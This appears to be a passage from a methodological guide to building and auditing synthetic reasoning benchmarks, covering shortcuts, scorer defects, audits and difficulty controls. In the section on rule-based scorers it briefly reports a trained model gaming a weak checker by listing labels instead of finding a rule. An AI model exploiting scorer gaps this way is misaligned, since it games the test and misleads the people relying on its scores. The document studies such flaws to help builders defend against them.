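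The classifiers in the battery estimate how much a model could gain by learning the generator's patterns. They are most relevant to models trained on the generator's output, including by reinforcement learning. They also matter when the prompt contains worked examples, because a model may infer a pattern from a handful of examples that all have the answer "true". For a model that sees only the item, the builder should compare its wrong answers with those a simple habit would produce, or change a suspicious feature while keeping the gold answer the same. In a balanced benchmark, such a habit usually produces a cluster of similar errors rather than a high score.

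*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses both methods. Its generator, StorySim, starts from a storyboard that fixes the characters, a map of connected places, the length of the story and a few key events. It then fills in the other events at random. In one storyboard, Bob meets Alice and sees her leave for another room. She later moves again without his knowledge, and the question is where Bob thinks she is. A model biased towards recent information would name her final room, so Getachew and Saparov varied the number of steps between her two moves. They found no clear sign of this bias.

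The wrong answers suggested a different habit, as models often named the first place where the characters had met. OpenAI's o3-mini was the best model on questions about one person's belief but the worst when asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and it wrongly named the first meeting place much more often than the other models examined. Many failures had nothing to do with locations. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information, and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes ran out of space while reasoning. A builder should separate out such failures before attributing wrong answers to a habit.

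*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found that negative wording can mislead models. It tests models on conclusions that new evidence can overturn, such as the conclusion that a bird can fly because most birds can. After each new fact, the model labels the conclusion as still holding or not, and the fact as strengthening it, weakening it or having no effect. Once an exception has overturned the conclusion, another negative-sounding fact has no effect, but Llama-3.1-70B labelled such facts as weakening the conclusion 84% of the time in one part of the benchmark.

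Even the order of the two questions affected the results. Nearly all the models accepted supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. One version of Google's Gemma 4 seemed to be an exception, because its accuracy on the two was almost equal in the benchmark's default-rules section. When Sadhu and colleagues put the question about the new fact's effect first, the model's accuracy was 26 points lower on contrary evidence than on supporting evidence. A builder who had used only the original order would have reported a difference between models that depended on the order of the questions.

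Comparing two samplers can also help when testing general models. Vompa and Tammet gave RP and LP items to open models with about 30 billion parameters, using one worked example. When the models had to answer directly, their accuracy on LP items was close to chance from depth 2 onwards. When Qwen 3 could write out its reasoning, it scored above 90% on both sets. The two samplers leave different patterns, so high scores on both are good evidence that Qwen 3 was applying the rules.

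### Prior knowledge as a shortcut

A model can also answer without using the story if it already knows the answer, which is a risk whenever an item uses real people, places or facts. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measures this with two versions of the same world, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One version keeps the real names and the other replaces them, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent. Each version has over 6,000 documents, with the same sentences and links. The question of who Ryan Reynolds's birth city is named after becomes the same question about Derek Veylan's birth city.

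The difference in score between the two versions is the knowledge advantage:

`KA = P_real − P_invented`

Gu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without any documents, the models had an F1 score of about 20 on the real version and almost 0 on the invented one. When the models received the documents needed for each question along with some irrelevant ones, they lost this advantage on the real version and sometimes did better with invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model remembers about real people can distract it from the text.

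Most generated stories resemble that last test because the prompt contains all the facts, so real names may matter less in them than the closed-book result suggests. Real names matter more when the model has to decide where to look. In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by following links. With only the links visible, GPT-5-mini succeeded 31 percentage points more often in the real world than in the invented one, and Gemini 20.5 points more often. Showing the full text of each page reduced these gaps to about 22 and 13.5 points. The models' written reasoning often mentioned real places they had not yet seen on any page, which suggests they were using remembered facts to plan their route.

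DERELAB goes further and replaces ordinary words with invented ones such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so a model can't skip the rules and answer from memory that penguins cannot fly. The invented words leave the layout of the prompt, the spread of answers and negative wording unchanged, and the paper's own results show that two of these can affect a model's answers. Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion that correct answers can then come only from reasoning over the text is therefore too strong.

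### DecisionPivot as an example of reporting

A good report on a benchmark gives the results of its shortcut tests and says which shortcuts remain. Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionPivot*, provide a recent example. Their October 2026 benchmark includes 7,800 generated items in 13 families, covering decisions such as whether a booking can go ahead. They tested mainly decision models, which give a probability for each of a fixed list of answers. For each family, they report the best score possible from simple guessing, followed by the results of several limited programs. These are four examples:

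| Decision | Simple guessing | Question and options | Text length | Words in the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the booking go ahead? | 50.0% | 46.4% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| Is the tool call valid? | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 52.7% |
| Should the case be approved, denied or escalated? | 33.3% | 26.0% | Not tested | 23.8% |
| Which case is at a given place in the queue? | 20.0% | 21.3% | Not tested | 19.3% |

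With 600 items in each family, a score of 52.7% is well within the range of chance. The low scores on approvals probably come from the design of the data. A program trained on two cases from a group of three will guess one of the answers it has already seen for the third case, which has a different answer. Keeping each group entirely in the training set or the test set avoids this.

Zhuang and colleagues also report a shortcut that none of the simple tests caught. For tool calls, a program that checks only the schema, which describes the inputs a tool accepts, gets 91.7% of the items right. The program does some reasoning but ignores the rest of the case. Counting words would not expose this shortcut, so the builder has to think of partial solutions and test each one.

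They also list the faults in the first version and what they changed. In the harder booking items, a simple check of opening hours, seats or equipment could reject 60% of the impossible bookings. They reduced this share to 30% at the middle level and 15% at the hardest. In the easiest queue items, sorting by the class of each case gave the right answer 37% of the time, and they state this rule openly in the new version. Publishing such figures lets readers judge how much of a score could come from a shortcut.

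The items come in groups that differ in a decisive detail. In one pair, a product costs 476.80 Swedish kronor, and the total with shipping must be less than 500.84. Shipping costs 24.03 in one item and 24.05 in the other, so the totals are one hundredth of a krona below and above the limit. The group counts as correct only if the model answers every item in it correctly:

`group accuracy = groups with every answer right / all groups`

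A model that says "yes" to both items gets 50% under ordinary scoring and 0% under group scoring. Relying on any other feature that the two items share is equally useless. Group scoring also lowers the score expected from guessing, to 25% for a pair of yes-or-no questions. On 2,400 such pairs, Cloudflare's Clef 27B gave a higher probability of "yes" to the item whose answer was "yes" in 78.6% of pairs, but answered both items correctly in only 25.0%. It could often detect the difference between the items, but its group score was no better than guessing.

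Group scoring does not protect against a feature that changes with the answer. The schema check gets about 50 of the 600 tool-call items wrong. Even if each error fell in a different pair, it would still get about 250 of the 300 pairs right, or about 83%.

Zhuang and colleagues generated 4,200 new items from seven of the families, and 34 models ranked in almost the same order as before. Sadhu and colleagues found stable scores across 20 random seeds. Such tests show that a result does not depend on which items happened to be generated, but they cannot reveal a shortcut, because new items from the same generator contain the same patterns. They also cannot show whether models built by the benchmark's makers have an advantage. The two highest-scoring decision models in DecisionPivot come from StartLux, the company behind the benchmark.

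### New wordings and new story plans

A builder can reserve some templates for the test so that a model trained on the other items cannot rely on familiar sentences, as CLUTRR did with its human paraphrases. For a general model, the equivalent is to test the same items in more than one wording. Zhuang and colleagues had a language model rewrite items from eight families as emails, tickets or memos, and checked every fact. Between 6% and 21% of individual answers changed, but group accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 points for any of 11 models, mainly because gains and losses cancelled out.

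Rewording a problem doesn't change patterns in the hidden world. A SimpleLogic problem with 80 rules still has 80 rules after a rewrite, and its answer is still probably "true". To remove these patterns, the builder has to vary the events and relationships themselves.

In StorySim, GPT-4 and R1 answered every question correctly when a five-event story followed the original Sally and Anne plot, but scored 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length about what one character believes. The models had probably seen many versions of the original in training, although the random stories may also have been harder to follow. Twelve students who had not seen the task before averaged 96% on StorySim's questions.

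Adding random events around a fixed plan can still leave a perfect shortcut. In the settings Getachew and Saparov list for their main experiment on one person's belief, Bob and Alice always meet at step 10, and at step 11 Alice always moves to the room that is the correct answer. A model trained on these stories could learn to read only that event. Choosing the time of the meeting at random would remove this pattern, but Alice always makes exactly one more move after that, so the answer would still be the second-to-last room she enters. The builder would also need stories in which Bob sees her final move, and others in which she moves several times without his knowledge.

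## Auditing the generator and the scoring program

A generator can pass every test for shortcuts and still contain an ordinary programming error, such as comparing two answers wrongly or printing a different date from the one it used in a calculation. To find such errors, someone has to check that the hidden world, the text, the gold answer and the scorer agree in every task. In August 2026, Sileo and colleagues reported doing this for their own collection, REASONING CORE, and for REASONING GYM and SynLogic.

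### How the audit worked

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and later GPT-5.6, read the source code along with sample prompts, gold answers and scorers. Separately, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered sampled items at the two lowest difficulty levels. Sileo and colleagues chose easy items on purpose, because errors are easier to spot and isolate there. Whenever an answer received less than full marks, they took four further steps:

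1. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7, judged what had gone wrong.
2. A person reviewed the case.
3. If the fault was real, the team reproduced it by hand and reduced it to a minimal example.
4. They added a regression test, which reruns the example after later changes to the code and fails if the fault returns.

They never treated a model's judgement as proof.

Sampling answers cannot expose a scorer that gives full marks to everything, because no answer looks suspicious. Someone has to read the code or submit wrong answers on purpose. Every generator in REASONING CORE has an automatic routine that does some of this testing. It cannot verify that the gold answer is right, but it confirms that the scorer gives that answer full marks, does not accept every answer taken from unrelated items, and does not crash on an empty or garbled answer.

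The tasks an audit flags can depend a lot on how it searches. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), an audit of a programming benchmark, a model compared each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This method flagged 161 tasks. A separate review of failed attempts flagged 54, including 39 that the first method had not flagged.

Sileo and colleagues confirmed material defects in 13 of REASONING GYM's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. They counted only defects that occur with the default settings. These counts do not give the share of wrong items, because some defects affect every item in a task and others only a few.

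The audit is not a basis for ranking the three collections either. Sileo and colleagues repeatedly corrected their own collection during development but examined the other two afterwards, and they describe those audits as neither independent nor blinded. The results also apply to only one version of each library, and the maintainers may have made corrections since.

### Five defects

These five examples show different ways in which the parts of an item can disagree:

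| Task | Fault | Parts that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life (REASONING GYM) | Any non-empty answer gets full marks | Gold answer and scorer |
| Family relationships (REASONING GYM) | Some gold answers reverse the relation | Text and gold answer |
| Siblings (REASONING GYM) | The question is about a man with no link to the family | Hidden world and text |
| Futoshiki (SynLogic) | The clues contradict the stored solution | Hidden world and text |
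| Minesweeper (SynLogic) | The gold answer leaves out some mines | Hidden world and gold answer |

The Game of Life task asks whether a pattern in a grid simulation will halt, and the gold answer is the text "True" or "False". The scorer converts both the gold answer and the model's answer with Python's `bool` function, which returns `True` for any non-empty text, including "False". The scorer therefore marks every non-empty answer correct, and a model that always writes something scores 100%.

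The family task gets some in-law relations backwards. Suppose Ana is married to Ben, and Ruth is Ben's mother. If the question is what relation Ana is to Ruth, the answer is "daughter-in-law", but the code works out what Ruth is to Ana and stores "mother-in-law". This happens only when the second person in the question is a parent of the first person's spouse, so checking a few questions about siblings and grandparents would not reveal the error.

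An item from the faulty sibling template might read:

> Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Tom's brother have?

The story says that Alice's brother has three sisters, counting Alice, but the question is about Tom, whom the program chose separately and never connected to her family. A model that answers "unknown" is right, but the scorer marks it wrong. The determinacy test would catch this error if it starts from the facts in the story.

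In futoshiki, the player fills a square grid so that each number appears once in every row and column. Signs between neighbouring cells show which number is larger. SynLogic's generator fills the grid correctly, but then chooses each sign at random without looking at the numbers. Each sign has a one-in-two chance of being right, and the default puzzle has four signs:

`(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%`

Only about one stored solution in 16 therefore satisfies all the signs. The other puzzles may have a different solution or none at all. The builder can fix the generator simply by deriving each sign from the two numbers beside it.

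The minesweeper task asks for all the hidden cells that must contain mines. In this small board, made up to show the fault, the letters are hidden cells and each number counts the mines in the cells around it, including diagonally:

```
A B C
1 2 1
0 1 1
0 1 D
```

SynLogic's solver uses one rule. If a number has as many mines left to find as it has hidden neighbours, all those neighbours are mines. This rule identifies D, which is the only hidden cell next to the numbers around it, but it misses A and C, which must also be mines. The 2 means that two of A, B and C are mines. One of the 1s beside it means that exactly one of A and B is a mine, and the other means the same for B and C. If B were a mine, neither A nor C could be, and the 2 would have only one mine next to it.

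The solver misses A and C because it never combines clues. It stores D as the complete answer, so a model that correctly lists A, C and D does not match it. The generator's uniqueness check does not catch this, because it passes as soon as the rule has found one mine. A complete solver would test each hidden cell by looking for a valid board without a mine there.

Two other defects go undetected even though the code includes checks that could catch such errors. In one REASONING GYM integration task, the solver sometimes stores the unsolved integral as the gold answer. The scorer checks answers by differentiating them, which turns the unsolved integral back into the original function, so the gold answer passes. One of SynLogic's star puzzles has a fixed default solution in which two stars touch, which the rules forbid. The generator includes a function that would detect this, but returns the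 default solution without calling it.

People who review each part separately can easily miss such disagreements. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to compare the instructions, reference solution, scorer and software environment of each task in a benchmark of scientific data analysis. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed, although nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark. In one task, the instructions named a file of data recorded at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a different file, recorded at 100 hertz. Their audit of 50 tasks from another benchmark cost less than $15.

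### When several answers are valid

Sileo and colleagues list tasks with more than one valid answer separately and do not count them as defects. The stored answer in these tasks is correct, and a better scorer could accept the other valid answers. They found ten generators of such tasks in SynLogic and six in REASONING GYM.

The scorer matters as much as the gold answer to anyone using the scores. The scorers supplied with the six REASONING GYM tasks reject alternative answers. For example, the scorer for one number puzzle compares the model's grid with the stored grid cell by cell. Including these tasks would raise the number affected from 13 to 19, although one of the six is a cipher that usually has only one sensible reading in English.

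The effect on a perfect solver is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share `u` of items has `m` equally good answers, that the generator stores one of them, and that the scorer accepts nothing else. If the solver is equally likely to give any of the `m` answers, its expected score is:

`(1 − u) + u/m = 1 − u(1 − 1/m)`

If 10% of items have two correct answers and the scoring program accepts only one, a perfect solver should expect to score 95% (0.90 + 0.05). If those items have many correct answers, the expected score approaches 90%. A model could still score 98% if it tended to give the same answers as the generator, for example because both always list names alphabetically. A difference between two models near the top may therefore reflect how often they match the generator's choices rather than how well they reason.

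Wrong gold answers lower the score more, because a perfect solver is marked wrong on every affected item. If another 2% of items have wrong gold answers, the expected score in the example falls from 95% to 93%. Scoring questions in groups makes this worse. If 1% of gold answers are wrong and each group has five questions, about 4.9% of groups contain at least one wrong gold answer (1 − 0.99⁵).

Faults can also distort comparisons between models while barely changing the average score. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited a set of programming tasks, corrected the tests and rescored the same stored programs. Average accuracy on 135 tasks rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

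### Choosing how to score answers

Each way of scoring makes its own mistakes. The examples in the first two rows use the lamp story, where the gold answer is "office", and simple numerical answers:

| Method | Good responses it may reject | Bad responses it may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the gold answer | "The office." | None, if the gold answer is right |
| Match after removing capitals, punctuation and words such as "the" | "In the office", or "180 minutes" for "3 hours" | "−3" for "3", if the program removes the minus sign |
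| Check against the rules of the task | A valid answer in an unexpected format | An answer that breaks a rule the program does not check |
| Check of the written reasoning as well | Sound reasoning that skips a step or takes another route | A tidy argument that does not reflect how the model found the answer |

Exact match works well when the prompt lists the permitted answers, as it can when the answers are rooms or family relations. Builders sometimes loosen it by searching for the gold answer anywhere in the response, but this accepts "not the office" as "office" and "mother-in-law" as "mother".

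Programs that normalise answers still reject many correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested three widely used programs for checking mathematics answers. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers. That share fell to 78% on a harder set of problems. It was also lower for stronger models, whose correct answers to difficult problems are harder to match. Such programs could therefore understate the progress of new models.

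Small details can cause a scoring program to mark answers incorrectly. *TinyV* (2025) describes a program that rejected "f(x)=2x" because the gold answer had spaces in it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit of four versions of common mathematics checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of mathematically identical rewrites of the gold answers. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. Error rates should be lower for one-word answers, because mathematical expressions can be written in many forms.

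A scorer that checks answers against the rules can accept any valid answer, but it may also accept invalid ones if it leaves out a rule in the prompt. In REASONING GYM's boxnet task, the prompt requires several robot arms to move boxes efficiently and without getting in each other's way. The scorer carries out the actions one at a time, skips any that are invalid and counts the boxes that disappear. It never checks for conflicts or efficiency. Models can learn to exploit such gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that on a benchmark about discovering rules, the checker tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule.

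A language model can also compare the response with the gold answer. It handles unexpected wording better but tends to accept wrong answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected). A rule-based program produced no false positives and 10.4% false negatives on the same mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues combined the two by asking a model only about answers that the program had rejected. This raised the share of right answers recognised by about three percentage points, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

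Even a perfect comparison of final answers gives credit to a model that reached the right answer by mistake. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* gives an example from a generated arithmetic problem. The model should have added 7 to the number of an owl's organs, but it added 7 to the number of the owl's cells. Both numbers were 0, so the answer was still right. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers to mathematics problems (6.6%) came with low-quality reasoning.

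To catch these cases, the scorer has to check the written steps too. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls reasoning valid if each step follows the rules of the subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Such a check can be too strict. The program in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* also rejected a solution with a correct answer because it used an undefined symbol, which may have been only a slip in notation. In *EngTrace* (2025), a generated benchmark of engineering problems, a program checks the final value, the expected intermediate values and the arithmetic, and a language model judges whatever the program cannot settle. Reporting separate scores for answers and reasoning lets readers see how often the two disagree.

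The scorer needs its own tests, whatever method it uses. In their checklist, Sileo and colleagues recommend testing it with valid, invalid and malformed answers, and with small changes designed to fool it. If the scorer crashes or runs out of time, the model should receive no credit, and the builder should record the failure separately from wrong answers.

### Working out the answers twice

A builder can check the gold answers by computing them with a second solver. This works best if whoever writes it has seen the story but not the first solver's code, because a mistake copied from that code would give the same wrong answer in both solvers.

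*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Chinese logic problems. Students wrote short problems, and language models then made them longer and harder without solving them, so the answers could not be read from a hidden world. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 independently translated each finished problem into variables and rules, and logic solvers calculated the answers from both translations. A human expert then reviewed the translations with help from a model. The released benchmark contains only items on which the two corrected translations agreed.

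The review showed that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems:

| First answers | What the review found | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Both translations were correct | 58.7% |
| Agreed | Both needed correction | 27.0% |
| Agreed | The problem was ambiguous | 14.3% |
| Disagreed | One translation needed correction | 81.1% |
| Disagreed | Both needed correction | 5.3% |
| Disagreed | The answers differed only in notation | 9.5% |
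| Disagreed | The problem was ambiguous | 4.2% |

A faulty translation can still lead to the right answer, so the 27.0% is not necessarily the share of answers that were wrong. But a builder who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed all of these faults, as well as the ambiguous problems on which both models made the same choice.

Two of the checks would also work for a generator's rules. To find a missing rule, the reviewer checks whether the text forbids any world that the translation allows. If a family puzzle allows a child with two mothers and two fathers, for example, it probably lacks a rule about parents. To find an invented rule, the reviewer removes one rule and checks whether the text permits any of the worlds that become possible. Removing CLUTRR's faulty rule about grandparents would allow the world in which Carl is Ana's father-in-law. The story permits that world,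 so the rule should not exclude it.

*HyperLogic* uses one of the seven models it tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to judge whether each response means the same as the gold answer. This is a weakness in the scoring because the model could favour its own responses. Comparing responses with a fixed answer leaves little room for that, but a judge from outside the test would remove the doubt.

### How many items to check

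Reading every item is rarely practical, but a random sample can limit how many errors are likely to remain. If a share `p` of all items is faulty, the chance that `n` randomly chosen items contain no fault is `(1 − p)ⁿ`. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

If 300 items contain no errors, the limit is about 1%. It falls to 0.5% with about 600 error-free items and to 0.1% with about 3,000. A single error among 300 items raises the limit to about 1.6%.

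The calculation assumes that the checkers recognise every fault and that the sample is random. The easy items that Sileo and colleagues gave to Haiku helped to find faults, but they could not give an error rate for the whole collection, because some faults may appear only in harder items. Checking only the items that a model gets "wrong", as Yang and colleagues did with CLUTRR, does not give an error rate either.

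An overall limit can also hide a fault in one part of a large collection. If a builder spreads 300 checks evenly over 105 tasks, each task gets about three, and a fault in a tenth of one task's items would escape them 73% of the time (0.9³). The builder should therefore also check items from every task, template and branch of the code, including rare ones such as the questions about in-laws.

### Mistakes in the audit itself

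An audit is also a program with its own scorer and assumptions, and its results can look convincing even when it has failed. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (July 2026) describe five kinds of mistake they made while testing five safety benchmarks. They changed the wording or content of benchmark items to see whether the scores of two small models moved only when they should.

| Mistake | Example | False impression |
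|---|---|---|
| The change never reached the model | New labels for the answer options did not appear in the prompts of two benchmarks | New labels do not affect the score |
| The program could not read the answers | It recognised 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | The model answers badly |
| The scorer did not follow the benchmark's rules | It counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct, so a biased model scored 99% | The model is very fair |
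| The statistics ignored which original and changed items belonged together | The margins of error were unreliable | The result is more or less certain than it really is |
| The measure did not suit the benchmark | One model's answers did not change when the people described did | The benchmark is broken, although the model may simply be fair |

Li and colleagues introduced one of these faults while repairing another. To classify statements as toxic or not, their new scorer compared the probabilities of two possible words, but it had access to only the 50 most likely words. Usually neither word was among them, so the scorer fell back on a default answer, and rewording the items appeared to have no effect. They found the fault only when they looked at the probabilities behind the scores.

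This is a single case study, so it does not show how common such mistakes are. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a record of each fault, including how it affected the reported numbers, whether a repair introduced it, and which test now detects it. That test should fail on the old code, because a test that passes both before and after the repair does not detect the fault.

Audits by language models also need human confirmation before a builder deletes the flagged items. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine over 34,000 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the model reported serious faults in 25.7% of the tasks. When people checked 56 of these findings, they fully confirmed 73%. In a test with Opus 4.6, the method also missed 7 of 21 problems that the maintainers of one benchmark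 had independently decided to fix.

*SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of scientific programming, guards against mistaken repairs by having a separate reviewer reproduce each fault and try to prove the correction wrong. The project also reruns all its reference solutions before each release. The reruns showed that five groups of gold values had changed because newer versions of the surrounding software calculated them differently. Reading the code could not have revealed this, since the code was identical. On four of the five groups, all four models with comparable results had failed with the old values and passed with the new ones.

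## Controlling difficulty and reading the scores

A builder can make an item harder in several ways, and most of them change something else as well:

| Control | What the builder changes | What often changes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth | The number of inference steps on the path to the answer | Story length |
| Number of distractors | The number of facts the answer does not need | Story length |
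| Kind of distractor | The place where the extra facts join the needed ones | The number of routes to the answer |
| Branching | The number of facts or quantities that combine in one step | The number of operations, and story length |
| Story length | The amount of text around the needed facts | The distance between facts that belong together |
| Form of inference | Whether the model follows events forwards or works back to a hidden one | The number of possible answers |

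How much distractors add to difficulty depends on their kind as well as their number. CLUTRR can add three kinds to the chain from Iris to Theo. Disconnected facts are the easiest to ignore because they name no one in the chain. Irrelevant facts do name someone in the chain, as a fact about Theo's sister names Theo. Supporting facts form the detour through Carl, which also leads to the right answer.

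### Separating depth from length

Adding needed events to a story also makes it longer, unless the builder prevents it. If accuracy falls, the model may have trouble with long chains or with long texts. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, acknowledge that chain length and text length usually rise together in their generated tasks.

A third kind of story separates them. In this example the scores are invented:

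| Story | Events the answer needs | Other events | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and shallow | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Long and shallow | 5 | 15 | 90% |
| Long and deep | 20 | 0 | 60% |

Of the 35 points lost between the short story and the deep one, 5 are also lost in the long, shallow story, which has no extra depth. A builder who compared only the short and deep stories would wrongly attribute all 35 to depth. The 15 other events add distractors as well as length, so a careful builder would also test a version padded with neutral sentences, such as remarks about the weather.

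Two controls can also do more damage together than either does alone. In one of Malek and colleagues' tasks, models counted how often each word on a list occurred in a paragraph. These are the shares of problems that three models solved in at least one of five tries:

| Words to count | Minimum paragraph length | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
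| 1 | 150 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 6 | 50 | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| 6 | 150 | 95% | 35% | 30% |

A longer word list made no difference to R1 when the paragraph was short, and a longer paragraph made hardly any difference when the list had only one word. When both were long, R1 failed on most problems. A builder who varied one control at a time from the easiest setting would have missed this.

Another method is to keep the problem and change only its setting. Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, took nested calculations such as `MAX(SUM(2, 1), 4)` and had language models turn each into a story of about 10,000 tokens. The story never states an intermediate result. The sum of 2 and 1, for instance, becomes a spaceport's "Daily Cell Intake". Each model attempted the same 1,000 problems in both forms:

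| Model | Bare calculation | Inside a story |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 55.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 32.2% |

The calculations are identical, so their depth cannot explain the fall. But the stories add length, distractors and indirect wording at once, and the models that wrote and checked them may have missed errors in some of them. Putting the bare calculation in the middle of 10,000 tokens of unrelated text would show how much of the fall comes from length alone.

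Size can have the same effect as depth. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) generates questions about networks of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points, which take roughly 200, 1,000, 9,000 and 117,000 tokens to write out. Qwen2.5-72B answered 31.7% of questions about the smallest networks correctly and 0.5% about the largest, but the text also grew nearly 600-fold. The set of tasks changed too, because the program skipped any network that took more than ten minutes to generate. A fair comparison across sizes would include only the tasks that exist at every size. Wang and colleagues also found that combining four tasks in one question, rather than asking just one, lowered scores by about 20 points on average.

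### A grid of depth and complexity

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, whose world of owners, possessors and breakages appeared earlier, arranges its items in a grid. Depth runs from one to ten events that affect the object in question. Complexity has six levels:

| Level | Objects with their own events | People | Chance that objects' histories share people | Chance of exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
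| 1 | 1 | 5–8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 8–12 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 10–15 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 12–18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 15–22 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 5 | 18–25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each of the 60 combinations, or cells, has 80 stories. Without equal numbers, a generator could produce mostly stories of medium depth and complexity, and the average would then hide the scores on stories where both are at an extreme.

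The grid shows whether a model does better on long histories or crowded ones, but not which part of the crowding causes errors. Between levels 4 and 5, the story gains an object, several people, more overlap and more exchanges. The story also gets longer along both axes of the grid. If each of five objects had ten events, the story would have about 50 events, compared with ten at level 1. Testing whether exchanges are the problem requires changing that setting alone.

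The form of inference made the largest difference. All 18 outside models in the paper did worse at recovering a hidden event or starting fact than at following stated events. These five are examples:

| Model | Following stated events | Recovering hidden ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.5% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 13.5% |

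The confusion between gifts and sales described earlier may explain some of this gap. The two kinds of question also differ in how many answers are possible. An object is either intact or broken, while a hidden event has a type, one or more people and an object. But the gap also appeared in small models that the researchers trained from scratch on this world. As model size increased 20-fold, from 51 million to 1.02 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 65.5% on stated events and from 20.7% to 33.5% on hidden ones, so the gap grew from about 26 points to 32.

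Some of the lower scores probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B got 10.6% on stated events, while the much smaller and older Qwen3-8B got 39.1%. The scorer requires a complete sequence of states in the expected form, and a model that writes its work in another form can fail every item. A builder should count the responses the scorer couldn't read before ranking models on such a test.

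### Why random logic problems are often easy

A large problem can still be easy. This is clearest in satisfiability problems, where the question is whether a list of conditions can all be true together. One condition might be "Alice is brave, or calm, or not tired." It rules out only one of the eight combinations of those three properties, so a random description of Alice meets it with probability 7/8. With *n* properties and *m* random conditions of this kind, the average number of descriptions that meet all of them is:

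`2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ`

With 20 properties, there are about a million possible descriptions to begin with:

| Conditions | Conditions per property | Average number of descriptions left |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | About 5,000 |
| 85 | 4.25 | About 12 |
| 160 | 8 | About 0.0006 |

With 40 conditions, a solver quickly finds one of the thousands of valid descriptions. With 160, nearly every problem is impossible, and the solver usually reaches a contradiction after a few guesses. In between, a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until many guesses later, and the solver then has to go back and try again. Large problems switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.27 conditions per property, and problems near that point take the most search.

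Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) applied this to language models in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*. They pointed out that earlier benchmarks such as RuleTaker sampled their theories without checking whether the resulting problems were hard, and they expressed problems from the difficult region in English. The models of the time did surprisingly well after enough training, but had limited ability to solve problems larger than those they had trained on.

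Rule theories like the earlier one about Alice need no guessing, because the solver can apply each rule as soon as its conditions hold. Adding rules makes the theories longer but never creates this kind of search. To create it, a builder has to allow statements with "or" or an equivalent form of negation.

Sampling near the switch from mostly possible to mostly impossible problems also removes a shortcut. If the number of conditions per property varies from 2 to 8, a model can guess "possible" for low values and "impossible" for high ones. The builder should keep this ratio fixed and include equal numbers of both answers. Recording how many guesses the solver had to undo on each item also helps, because two problems of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. However, this count measures difficulty for the solver, and different problems may be hard for a language model.

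### How small slips add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability `p`, that its slips are independent, and that one slip spoils the answer. Its accuracy on an item with `k` steps is then:

`accuracy = pᵏ`

| Steps | 99% right per step | 99.9% right per step | 99.99% right per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
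| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
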